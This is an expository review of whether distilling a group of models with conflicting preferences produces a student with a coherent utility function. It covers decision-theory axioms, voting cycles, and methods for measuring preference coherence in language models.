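# Whether distilling a group of disagreeing models yields a more coherent single agent

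## What distillation copies and what a coherent agent would be

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to behave like another model or several models at once. The training algorithm adjusts the student's parameters until its outputs are close to those of the models it imitates on the same inputs. Engineers use the method mostly to cut costs, since a student can be far smaller than the models it copies.

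A student can copy several models, called members, only if some rule first turns their outputs into one output for it to match. The members and the rule together make up the group. In most published work, the members all attempt the same task and differ only in the mistakes they make. The harder case is a group whose members want different things, meaning that they tend to choose different outcomes across many inputs. Although the student is a single network, whether it has a single set of preferences depends on what the training procedure rewards and on what counts as a single set of preferences.

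### Training a student on a group's outputs

An ensemble is a set of separately trained models whose outputs an engineer combines, for instance by averaging them. The combination tends to beat the individual models, but Li, Peng and colleagues noted in *Deep Model Fusion* (2023) that using it means storing and running all of them. One way to avoid this is to average the models' parameters instead of their outputs, which works for networks that are already similar. Li and colleagues cite a result in which averaging the parameters of two image classifiers that started from different random weights gave a network with an error close to 90 per cent, which is what guessing would give on a ten-class problem. Distillation needs only the members' outputs, so the members may differ in size and design.

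*Using a Neural Network to Approximate an Ensemble of Classifiers*, an early example of distillation, describes a network trained on artificial data that was sampled to resemble the original data and labelled by the ensemble. In 2006, Bucilă, Caruana and colleagues used the same idea, which they called model compression, to train small networks with about a thousandth of the parameters of the ensembles they copied. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean later introduced the term "knowledge distillation" in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) and credited Caruana's group with the first version of the method. *Distilling Model Knowledge*, a thesis from the same year, describes model compression and knowledge distillation as similar in principle.

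In Hinton's version the student learns from probabilities. Suppose that a network has to pick one of K answers. It computes a score z_k for each answer k, and a function known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

q_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The number T, the temperature, is normally 1. A higher T flattens the distribution, so that differences between very unlikely answers become large enough to learn from. Now let p_k be the probability that the group gives to answer k at the same temperature. The distillation loss is the cross-entropy between the two distributions:

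L = − Σ_k p_k log q_k

Training lowers the average of L over many inputs. The derivative of L with respect to the student's score z_k is (q_k − p_k) / T, which is zero for every k exactly when the student's probabilities equal the group's.

*A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of what distillation adds to ordinary training. A photograph is labelled "cat", and the model being copied gives probabilities of 0.72 to cat, 0.20 to fox, 0.06 to dog and 0.02 to rabbit. A student that gives the same four probabilities has a loss of about 0.81. A student that gives 0.97 to cat and 0.01 to each of the others also names the right animal, but its loss is about 1.31 because it is more certain than the model it copies. If that model were a group whose members split over the answer, the student would have to learn the split.

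Engineers often add a second term that rewards the correct label, usually with a lower weight. A question about which of two outcomes is better has no correct label, so for preferences only the imitation term remains. That term compares the student's answer to each question with the group's answer to the same question, but doesn't compare the student's answers with each other. A student could therefore contradict itself between two questions without penalty if the group contradicted itself in the same way.

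Distillation copies a group of models well on ordinary tasks. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech recognition networks with the same design and data, varying only their random starting weights. One such network labelled 58.9 per cent of short audio frames correctly, and averaging the predictions of all ten raised this to 61.1 per cent. A single student trained on that average reached 60.8 per cent, keeping more than 80 per cent of the gain. They also note that a small student typically cannot match its targets exactly, so it could differ from the group in ways that accuracy does not show.

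In another experiment, they distilled a large network for reading handwritten digits into a smaller one, after removing every image of a 3 from the student's training material. The student still classified most threes correctly, because the large network's probabilities on images of other digits carried information about what a 3 looks like. It got 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test wrong, mainly because it had learned a bias term that made its score for "3" too low on every image. Correcting that one number cut the errors on threes to 14. The student had learned some of the large network's behaviour on inputs it was not trained on, but the choice of training material had also given it a skew that the large network did not have. Digits are very different from preferences, but a student that imitates a group on questions about some outcomes will also give answers about the rest, and the training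 loss has never checked those answers.

Distillation works the same way for language models. They produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each from many possible next tokens, so the loss applies at every position. Long outputs are harder to distill because an early deviation changes everything the student conditions on afterwards. A single choice avoids this problem. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe two states of the world to a model and ask it to respond with a single letter for the one it prefers. The model's preference is then a pair of probabilities, which a student can learn just as it learns the probabilities of cat and fox.

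### Preferences and utility functions

Decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, provides the vocabulary for consistent preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) entry starts from weak preference, where an agent weakly prefers B to A if it considers B at least as desirable as A. A well-ordered set of these preferences meets two conditions, completeness and transitivity. Completeness requires that for any two options, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other, and if it weakly prefers each to the other, it is indifferent. Transitivity requires that an agent who weakly prefers B to A and C to B also weakly prefers C to A.

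A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. Such preferences rank the options from worst to best, possibly with ties, and the ranks can serve as the numbers. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2, 3 represents the same preferences as 1, 2, 300.

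Measuring how much better one option is than another requires gambles. In the encyclopedia's example, someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as a holiday, and is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam counts as 0 and Cardiff as 1, then Bangkok counts as 3/4. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that this kind of measurement works under four conditions, which are completeness, transitivity, continuity (if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B) and independence (mixing the same third prize, with the same probability, into two lotteries does not change which is better). An agent who satisfies all four chooses as if it had a number for every outcome and always took the gamble with the highest average number. Any agent who chooses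 that way also satisfies the conditions. The theorem does not specify what the agent ought to value or require it to actually calculate these averages.

Independence is the most disputed of the four axioms in practice, because many people violate it in the Allais paradox, a well-known pair of choices between gambles, without seeming irrational. A student that ranks plain outcomes consistently but violates independence when choosing between lotteries is therefore behaving as many people do. Lacking a consistent ranking of plain outcomes would be a more serious failure of coherence.

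Completeness is almost trivially easy for a language model to satisfy. On the economists' theory of revealed preference, preferences are just dispositions to choose, so an agent that has to choose has a preference between any two options, according to the encyclopedia. A model that must answer with one letter therefore always has a preference in this thin sense. Most philosophers take preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and on their view a forced answer may have no judgement behind it. Experiments on networks mostly record choices, so claims about a student's coherence are primarily claims about how it chooses.

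Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, doubt that preferences must be transitive. Suppose that speed stands out when someone compares cars A and B, safety when they compare B and C, and beauty when they compare A and C. These philosophers see no reason why the three verdicts should form a ranking. John Broome replies that if the comparison changes how an option strikes the agent, the change belongs in the description of the option, and transitivity then holds. But if options can be redescribed freely, nearly any behaviour can be made to look consistent. A distilled student could reverse its choice between a polite question and a blunt one without contradicting itself, because "outcome A in a polite question" and "outcome A in a blunt question" would be different outcomes. So coherence here means choices that one utility function can represent and that also stay the same across wordings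 and contexts. The second condition is an addition to the theorem, which takes the list of options as given.

### Facts, wants and training noise

Two members of a group may choose differently because they have different beliefs or because they have different desires, and decision theory offers a way to separate these two reasons. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that if an agent's preferences over uncertain prospects satisfy certain axioms, a probability function for what the agent believes and a utility function for what it desires can together represent them.

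In the encyclopedia's example, a person can go for a walk with or without an umbrella. A dry walk without one is very comfortable (utility 1), a wet walk without one is miserable (0), and a walk with one is comfortable in any weather (0.8). A model that puts the chance of rain at 10 per cent leaves the umbrella at home, because the expected utility is 0.9 without it and 0.8 with it. A model with the same utilities that puts the chance at 50 per cent takes it. These two disagree about a fact, and a weather report could settle it. If two models instead agree that the chance is 30 per cent, they can still choose differently. One that gives a walk with the umbrella 0.8 takes it, while one that is more averse to carrying things and gives that walk 0.5 leaves it. A weather report would not remove this difference in utilities. An observer needs a pattern of many choices to tell the two kinds of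 disagreement apart, because either could explain a single choice.

Models can also disagree purely because of training noise. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech networks on the same data with the same objective, and the networks still made different errors because their starting weights differed. Preferences could vary in a similar way. A model that is nearly indifferent between two outcomes might lean slightly toward one after one training run and toward the other after a different run.

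Averaging is easy to defend when models disagree because of noise, since independent errors partly cancel, and often when they disagree about facts, since they may have seen different evidence. Fang and colleagues describe members that differ because they learned from different data or have different architectures, and the usual remedy is to give more weight to whichever member is more reliable on a given input. But reliability presupposes a right answer. When one member wants A and another wants B, neither is more accurate, so the weights must be chosen on some other basis. Nearly all the classic evidence that a student can match its ensemble concerns noise and facts, and researchers score it against correct labels. It shows that a student can learn an average, but it is much less informative about what happens when the members' wants conflict.

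### Three coherent models and an incoherent majority

The smallest case that shows the difficulty has three members and three outcomes, A, B and C, such as three projects competing for one grant. Model 1 ranks them A, B, C from best to worst. Model 2 ranks them B, C, A. Model 3 ranks them C, A, B. Each ranking is complete and transitive, and a utility function with the values 2, 1 and 0 represents it. The members agree on all the facts and differ only in their preferences. If the group chooses between two outcomes by majority vote, the result is as follows.

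| Question | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | A | B | A | A, two to one |
| B or C? | B | B | C | B, two to one |
| C or A? | A | C | C | C, two to one |

The majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so its preferences run in a circle. This is the paradox of voting, which the Marquis de Condorcet discovered and published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* entry, each voter has a best option but the majority has none, because for every option there is another that most voters prefer. The margins can be large. In the version in the encyclopedia's *Social Choice Theory* entry, a third of a large population holds each of the three rankings, so every majority in the circle is two thirds.

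An agent that really chose this way could be exploited through what decision theorists call a money pump. Suppose it holds A. It prefers C, so it pays a small fee to swap A for C. It then pays to swap C for B, and again to swap B for A. It now holds A again and is three fees poorer, although it approved of every trade. None of the three members would accept all three trades.

A student trained on this group could turn out in one of three ways.

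The student could be unified, with one ranking that it keeps in every wording and context. Any strict ranking must depart from the majority on at least one question, because the majority's preferences form a cycle. Each member's ranking departs from the majority on one question, and the other three possible rankings (C, B, A; A, C, B; and B, A, C) depart from it on two. A student indifferent between all three outcomes would also be unified, since a utility function can give them all the same number.

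The student could reproduce the group's conflict. In the plainest case, it answers the three questions with A, B and C, as the majority does, and so repeats the circle. Less visibly, it might answer like model 1 when the question arrives as a formal memo and like model 2 when it arrives as casual chat. It would then look coherent within either setting, and only a comparison across settings would expose the conflict. Chance can also hide the conflict. Suppose the group's output is the share of members that favour each answer, which is one of several possible rules, so the student learns to give each majority answer with probability 2/3. If it draws each answer independently, its three answers form a circle, in one direction or the other, a third of the time. If it in effect picks one member at the start of a conversation and answers as that member throughout, its answers never form a circle.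 Both students have the same probabilities on any single question, so a loss that scores single questions is the same for both.

The student could also acquire a disposition that no member had. No single answer to the three questions in the table can reveal this, because at least one member would give each possible answer. A fourth outcome, D, that all three members rank last, can reveal it. A student that chooses D over A does something that no member would do and that no vote among them could explain. The same is true of a student that always picks the first outcome listed, if the members ignore the order.

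These outcomes can overlap. A student that firmly ranks C first, B second and A last is unified, with a coherent set of preferences. At least one member of the group agrees with each of its pairwise choices, but no member holds the whole ranking.

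## How to measure coherence before and after distillation

An evaluator has to ask many related questions to tell a unified student from one that reproduces the group's disagreements. The members, the group and the student have to answer the same questions, because the student's score alone does not show whether distillation raised or lowered coherence.

Researchers have used four measurements that suit this purpose. The cycle rate is how often a model's preferences form a loop, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A utility fit checks how well one utility function predicts a large set of the model's choices. The monotonicity test varies one option from worse to better and checks that the model never picks a better version less often. Error-incoherence, which needs questions with correct answers, is the share of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated attempts.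 The same distilled model can do well on one measurement and badly on another.

### Counting preference cycles

To look for a cycle, an evaluator takes three outcomes (a triad), asks the model which it prefers in each of the three pairs, and checks whether the answers form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. The cycle rate is the fraction of triads that do. The three answers can form eight patterns, six of which are rankings and two of which are cycles, so a model that tosses a fair coin for every answer has an expected cycle rate of 1/4.

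For other models the rate depends on three probabilities. Let p be the probability that the model picks A over B, q the probability that it picks B over C, and r the probability that it picks C over A. If it draws its three answers independently, then

cycle rate = pqr + (1 − p)(1 − q)(1 − r)

In the running example, a student that learns the share of members who give each answer has p, q and r all equal to 2/3, so its cycle rate is 8/27 + 1/27 = 1/3. The same three rankings can also produce very different cycle rates.

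| How the student produces its three answers | Cycle rate |
|---|---|
| Draws each answer independently, with probability 2/3 for the majority's choice | 1/3 |
| Picks one member at random and gives that member's three answers | 0 |
| Always gives the majority's choice | 1 |
| Tosses a fair coin for each answer | 1/4 |

Independent draws from three perfectly consistent members produce more cycles than coin tosses. An evaluator who saw only a cycle rate of 1/3 might conclude that the student has no preferences, when it has copied its group exactly.

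The evaluator's procedure also changes the measured cycle rate, even when the student stays the same. For the student that picks one member per conversation, the rate is 0 if the evaluator asks all three questions in one conversation. If each question opens a new conversation, the student picks again each time, and the rate is 1/3. If the evaluator asks each question ten times in separate conversations and keeps the more common answer, breaking ties with a coin flip, the rate rises to about 0.63. With a hundred repetitions it is almost 1.

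Ordinary noise produces cycles too, but they become rarer when the evaluator repeats each question. For example, a student that ranks A above B above C and gives the answer that fits this ranking 90 per cent of the time will produce a cycle on 9 per cent of attempts if asked once about each pair. If the evaluator asks ten times about each pair and keeps the more common answer, the rate falls below 0.1 per cent. A cycle rate that falls with repetition therefore points to noise around one ranking, while a rate that rises points to cyclic preferences.

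Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 language models, 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary, for preference cycles among 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world. They estimated the probability of a cycle from randomly sampled triads. This probability fell steeply as models became more capable, measured by their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and it was below 1 per cent for the largest models. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in 25 per cent of triads, so this is strong evidence that the models' choices are mostly ordered.

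A low cycle rate on random triads is weaker evidence that a distilled student has no conflict in it, because most random triads are easy. The outcomes range from receiving a kayak to an asteroid that devastates the planet, and models with different preferences would still agree on how to rank many of them. Suppose that one triad in forty is like the running example and the rest never produce a cycle. Independent draws would then produce cycles in 1/3 × 1/40 of triads, or about 0.8 per cent, so a student could repeat every one of its group's conflicts and still have a cycle rate under 1 per cent.

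The evaluator should therefore also calculate the cycle rate on triads where the members disagree, which requires questioning the members before training. Such triads may be hard to find, because Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more similar utilities, which they suspect is due to overlapping training data. A group of large off-the-shelf models might have few conflicts to pass on, so a low cycle rate in the student could not be credited to distillation.

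### Fitting one utility function to many choices

A cycle count looks at three outcomes at a time. To judge a whole set of preferences, Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome o as a quantity that varies from one comparison to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). In a comparison between x and y, the model picks whichever has the higher utility at that moment. The probability that it picks x is

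P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If two outcomes have the same mean, the probability is 1/2. If their means are 1 apart and each has a variance of 0.5, it is Φ(1), or about 84 per cent.

The evaluator asks about many pairs of outcomes, in both orders and several times each, and fits the means and variances whose predicted probabilities best match the observed ones. The evaluator then tests how well the fit predicts choices on pairs that were left out of it. Mazeika and colleagues usually asked each question ten times at temperature 1. Since 500 outcomes form almost 125,000 pairs, they asked about a selection, favouring pairs whose fitted means were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons so far. The fitted utilities were more accurate for larger models.

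No Thurstonian model can reproduce the majority in the running example. Such a model gives A a better than even chance of beating B only if μ(A) > μ(B), so matching the majority would require μ(A) > μ(B) > μ(C) > μ(A). If all the variances are equal, the best fit gives the three projects the same mean and predicts 1/2 for every pair. But a strict ranking such as A, B, C still predicts the majority's choice on two of the three pairs. A cycle therefore forces at most one error in three pairs, and a few cycles among thousands of pairs barely lower the fit's accuracy.

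A group can contain a deep conflict and still fit perfectly by this standard. If we change the example so that models 1 and 2 rank the projects A, B, C and model 3 ranks them C, B, A, two thirds of the members prefer A to B, B to C and A to C. The ranking A, B, C then predicts the more common answer on every pair, so its accuracy is 100 per cent even though model 3 has the opposite ranking. The formula accounts for model 3's preferences through its variances, as if they were noise.

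To find such a conflict in a student, the evaluator can fit the utilities separately in each context and compare the results. Mazeika and colleagues did this for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, altered spelling and punctuation, rephrased the questions, relabelled the options, and placed the questions after long logs of software engineering work. The fitted means correlated strongly across all of these variations, while randomly generated utilities did not. This kind of check can detect a switch only if the evaluator varies the cue that triggers it. For example, a student that answers like model 1 in formal memos and like model 2 in casual chat would pass if the evaluator did not vary the formality.

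An evaluator who wants to detect new dispositions in the student has to keep the results for the two orders of the options separate. When GPT-4o was unsure between two outcomes, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the format allows only two answers. In support, they found that utilities predicted held-out choices much better after they averaged over both orders, which turns "always A" into an even split. Averaging is reasonable for fitting utilities, but it would hide a student's habit of choosing the first option, even if no member of the group had that habit.

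The same method extends to gambles, where the independence axiom applies. Mazeika and colleagues had models compare lotteries against plain outcomes, fitted a utility to each lottery, and compared that utility with the expected utility of the lottery's prizes. The gap between the two shrank as models became more capable. Repeating this test on a student and the group it was distilled from would show whether distillation also preserved consistency about risk.

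### Better and worse versions of one outcome

A model whose choices among a list of outcomes contain no cycles may still choose inconsistently when a new outcome is added. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, therefore tested models on outcomes that differ in a single respect. If a model picks A over B, and A+ is a better version of A, it should also pick A+ over B. A model that picks A over B, A+ over A, and B over A+ has a preference cycle, which is hard to excuse because A and A+ are nearly the same.

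Ajayi and colleagues took outcomes from the list compiled by Mazeika's group and kept those with a property that can improve or worsen by degrees. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-rung ladder with the original outcome in the middle. A ladder about a generator, for example, might run from a very poor one to an excellent one. People reviewed the ladders and picked out 35 for revision, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then checked whether the order of the rungs was clear. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed all the checks. The check for whether each step changed only the intended property was lenient. On that check, 9 ladders clearly passed, 22 clearly failed, and the 115 inconclusive ones counted as passes.

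The main experiment compared every rung with 30 fixed statements about other matters, 20 times each and in both orders. For each ladder and each statement, this gives seven win rates, p₁ to p₇, which are the fractions of trials in which the model picked that rung over the statement. The curve passes if

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃ ≤ p₄ ≤ p₅ ≤ p₆ ≤ p₇

With 100 ladders and 30 statements, each model produces 3,000 curves, and its monotonicity score is the percentage that pass. A curve fails if it dips even once, such as from 0.50 on the fourth rung to 0.48 on the fifth.

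The average score across 16 model configurations was 59.5 per cent. When the models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one about 97 per cent of the time, but their choices between these rungs and a third option often did not reflect that difference. The table gives scores for four of the models, with step-by-step reasoning off and on.

| Model | Reasoning | Curves that never dip (%) | Curves with a significant upward trend (%) | Better rung picked side by side (%) |
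|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | off | 25.3 | 86.1 | 95.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | on | 58.2 | 76.8 | 98.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | off | 54.1 | 82.3 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | on | 74.3 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | off | 41.3 | 77.2 | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | on | 58.6 | 66.3 | 99.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | off | 76.0 | 63.5 | 98.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | on | 80.1 | 58.0 | 98.2 |

The upward-trend column comes from the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which checks whether choices move in the expected direction as the rungs improve. It matters because a flat curve passes the monotonicity test. If a model rejects all seven rungs in favour of the same statement, its win rates are all zero and never dip. Opus 4.6 with reasoning has the highest monotonicity score of the 16 configurations but the lowest share of curves with an upward trend, so some of its passes probably come from curves that don't respond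 to the ladder. A student could also raise its monotonicity score by becoming more rigid.

The scoring method can affect measured coherence as much as the model does. Fifteen configurations answered in words at temperature 0, where a model nearly always repeats itself, so the 20 trials may amount to little more than one answer for each order. Many neighbouring win rates will then be exactly equal, and the monotonicity test counts ties as passes. Ajayi and colleagues scored the remaining model, an untuned version of GLM-4.5, from its log-probabilities. It had the lowest monotonicity score, 10.1 per cent, although 87.4 per cent of its curves had a significant upward trend. In an appendix, they attribute the low score to preferences that ran strongly in the wrong direction, which is hard to reconcile with so many upward trends. Exact probabilities almost never tie, so most of its curves may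 instead have failed because of tiny dips. If a researcher reads probabilities directly from the student but has to sample answers from group members behind a commercial interface, this mismatch alone could produce a difference in measured coherence.

Scores also varied by topic. With reasoning off, the models averaged 38 per cent on ladders about personal freedom, 40 per cent on religion and 68 per cent on life and species. With reasoning on, the figures were 39, 43 and 89. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models learned from text in which people disagree about religion and freedom, and that they reproduce those contradictions. A distilled student that repeats its group's conflict would be doing much the same. The evidence for this suggestion is weak because the religion score comes from one ladder, personal freedom from three, and life and species from four. If the religion ladder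 were badly ordered, every model would get the same low score on it.

### The conjecture that distilled models are more coherent

Ajayi and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the larger GPT-5.4 Standard, by 54.1 per cent to 41.3 with reasoning off and by 74.3 to 58.6 with reasoning on. Because developers often make small models by distilling large ones, Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that distillation itself could give a student more coherent values than its teacher. If that were also true of groups of teachers, it would largely answer whether a student of disagreeing models is more coherent than they are.

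Flat curves do not explain Mini's lead, because a larger share of its curves than Standard's had a significant upward trend in both reasoning settings. Mini's curves were also closer to a steadily rising or falling curve, so its lead does not come only from tiny dips that fail the strict test. On these questions, Mini seems more consistent than Standard.

Nano, the smallest model in the family, does not fit the conjecture. If distillation makes models more coherent and the smaller models are the distilled ones, Nano should also beat Standard. With reasoning off, it scored 25.3 per cent, far below Standard, and with reasoning on, the two were about level at 58.2 and 58.6 per cent. Nano may have gained coherence from distillation and lost more from being small, but we cannot separate the two effects with three models from one family. Size alone doesn't determine the ranking either, because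 Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, scored 60 per cent without reasoning.

The paper also doesn't describe how OpenAI trained the three models. Mini may have learned from Standard, from some other model, or partly from different data and rewards, and any of these could explain the gap. Even if Mini learned only from Standard, the comparison would involve a single teacher rather than a group of teachers with different preferences.

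If the effect is real, it may occur because a smaller network cannot copy every irregularity in its teacher's choices and settles on a simpler pattern. That would remove dips that follow no rule, but not necessarily a conflict between members, because a conflict can follow a simple rule that a small network learns easily, such as "prefer A in memos and B in chat."

A better test would distil a teacher whose training is known into students of several sizes, and include control students of the same sizes that are not trained on the teacher's outputs. The experimenter would run the ladders on all of them, then repeat the experiment with a group as the teacher. Reasoning settings and scoring methods would have to stay the same throughout. Switching reasoning on raised the scores of the GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 points, more than the gap between Mini and Standard, but it lowered the score of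 the tuned version of GLM-4.5 from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent. An evaluator therefore cannot correct for the setting by adding a constant.

### Whether measured preferences guide behaviour

All of these tests ask a model to choose between descriptions. A student could become much more coherent in these choices without behaving any differently in its work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for a connection between such choices and behavior.

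The researchers first fitted Thurstonian utilities to the choices of seven models about four kinds of outcome, three involving lives saved and one involving political policies. On pairs held back from the fit, the utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of choices on average and at least 88.9 per cent in every case. The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described the task as a competition and told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its text won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models judged which text was better without seeing the promise of funding.

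If the preferences worked as incentives, the texts written for a favoured outcome should have won more often. They won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons that were not ties, with a confidence interval from 48.7 to 53.6. None of the 28 model-task combinations showed a reliable advantage. Larger differences in utility did not help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays.

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the models were already writing as well as they could, and whether the judges could see differences in quality, by adding a plain instruction to make a great effort. Texts written with that instruction won 76.8 per cent of the time, with a reliable gain in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling a model "world-class" at the task, instead of "skilled" as in the comparison prompt, also helped. Promising to fund something harmful made the writing worse than promising nothing,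 so the models did react to some of the promised consequences. More than half of the main comparisons ended in ties, so the judges may have missed small effects.

The result concerns only whether a preference makes a model try harder. Mazeika and colleagues had earlier asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, and counted how often the free-form answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. For the largest models, it was more than 60 per cent of the time. Preferences from pairwise questions therefore seem to carry over to other questions about what to choose, but not to how well a model writes when promised a reward it would choose. More coherent answers after distillation are evidence about the student's choices, and claims about how it acts need tests of its actions.

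Zhou and Ackerman also report a result that seems to contradict the ladder experiment. Within the same religion, country or animal species, the utility of saving lives rose almost perfectly with the number saved, with an average rank correlation of 0.9998. Part of the difference may be that numbers are easier to order than descriptions. The rest is due to Zhou and Ackerman checking fitted utilities, which average over many comparisons, while Ajayi and colleagues checked each raw curve against a single statement. A fitted utility can rise smoothly even when the individual choices behind it contain many dips, so a student that looks coherent after fitting should also be checked on its raw curves.

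### Variation between attempts

A student can also be inconsistent by answering the same question differently each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures this by splitting a model's error into bias, the error of its typical answer, and variance, how far its attempts scatter around it.

Let y be the correct answer, written as a distribution with probability 1 on the right option. Let f_ε be the probabilities that the model gives on one attempt, where ε stands for everything that varies between attempts, such as random draws during generation or the worked examples in the prompt. Then

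average of CE(y, f_ε) = D(y ‖ f̄) + average of D(f̄ ‖ f_ε)

CE is the cross-entropy, which is also used as the distillation loss. D(a ‖ b) = Σ a_k log(a_k / b_k) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The term on the left is the error, followed by the squared bias and then the variance. The typical answer f̄ is an average of the log-probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Error-incoherence is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error.

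Suppose a question has two options. One model always gives the correct option a probability of 0.3. Another gives it 0.9 on half its attempts and 0.1 on the other half. Both have an average error of 1.20. The steady model's error is all bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. The erratic model's typical answer is an even split between the options, so 0.69 of its error is bias and the remaining 0.51 is variance, which makes its error-incoherence about 42 per cent. Average error therefore does not distinguish a model that is consistently wrong from one that is right half the time and badly wrong the other half.

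Hägele and colleagues applied this to several models that reason at length, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Longer attempts at the same question were also more error-incoherent than shorter ones, so question difficulty doesn't fully explain the rise. Larger models in the Qwen3 family were less error-incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were about as error-incoherent as smaller models or more so, although that trend was noisy. A fair comparison between a student and its group therefore needs questions of the same difficulty and answers of roughly the same length.

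This does not necessarily contradict the finding that reasoning raises monotonicity, because the two results concern different comparisons. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all but one model. The attempts that happened to run long varied most.

Preferences have no correct answer, so the bias term is undefined for them. For open-ended safety questions, Hägele and colleagues converted the answers into numerical vectors and reported only how much these varied. An evaluator could likewise report only the variance of a student's pairwise choices. The variance formula can also measure disagreement within a group if each member is treated as one attempt. If two members give A a probability of 0.9 and the third gives it 0.1, the variance term is about 0.45, and it is 0 if all three give the same probabilities. Calculating this for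 every question before training would show which questions the members disagree on, and the evaluator could then concentrate the cycle tests on those.

One experiment by Hägele and colleagues is a kind of distillation. They trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Each surface was a quadratic function, f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b), whose lowest point is at b. The training data consisted of positions on these surfaces and the step the optimiser took from each. The networks then had to produce whole sequences of steps on their own, starting each step from where the last one ended.

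Larger networks imitated the individual steps better and ended up closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error. They seem to learn where the optimiser is heading before they learn to get there reliably. The optimiser they imitated has a single goal and never contradicts itself, yet the networks' results still scattered over a sequence of steps. Some of the inconsistency in a distilled student can therefore come from imitation itself rather than from conflict in the group. However, this task is a simple numerical one, and a network that imitates a language model may behave differently.

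### Why removing variance does not unify preferences

Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and averaged the probabilities in ensembles of up to 32 answers. Doubling the ensemble size halved the variance but left the bias unchanged, so error-incoherence fell.

Every output in those ensembles came from the same model. Averaging worked because the attempts scattered around a typical answer, which the average recovered. Averaging would also make a student's preferences coherent if its typical answers to different questions form a ranking, but not otherwise. The student that follows the ranking A, B, C on 90 per cent of its answers meets this condition, so keeping the more common of ten answers to each question almost eliminates its cycles.

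Error-incoherence and cycle rate can move in opposite directions when a student has copied a circular majority, which prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The student's typical answer to each question is the majority's choice. Its preferences form a cycle a third of the time if it answers each question from a single draw, and 63 per cent of the time if it gives the more common answer from ten draws. As the number of draws grows, the cycle rate approaches 1 and the variance approaches zero. If the evaluator scored the majority's choices as correct, the student's error-incoherence would fall with more draws while its cycle rate rose.

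Conversely, a student that picks one member to imitate at the start of each conversation varies a great deal between conversations, although its choices within each one form a perfect ranking. Averaging its answers across conversations would remove the variation but produce circular preferences. Unifying the preferences requires choosing among the rankings, for instance by giving one member more weight than the others, and averaging repeated answers doesn't change the weights.

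## Choosing one training target from disagreeing preferences

The pooling rule, the formula that turns the members' answers into one training target, also sets how much each member's ranking counts. In the running example, where three models' rankings of projects A, B and C form a cycle, the pooling rule and the form of the student together determine whether the student always cycles, is exactly indifferent, or has a ranking that no member holds.

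### Majority vote, linear pool and log pool

Let P_i(o) be the probability that member i gives to answer o, and let β_i be that member's weight. The weights are at least zero and add up to 1. The three simplest rules are:

Majority vote: P(o) = 1 if the members whose likelier answer is o hold more than half of the weight, and 0 otherwise

Linear pool: P(o) = Σ_i β_i P_i(o)

Log pool: P(o) = (1/Z) Π_i P_i(o)^β_i, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1

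Drawing an answer from a linear pool is the same as picking one member at random, in proportion to the weights, and taking that member's answer. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) calls this a random dictatorship. A log pool gives each member something closer to a veto. Suppose two members give an answer a probability of 0.5 and a third gives it 0.001. With equal weights, the answer gets 0.33 from the linear pool and 0.09 from the log pool. If the third member gave it 0, the log pool would too.

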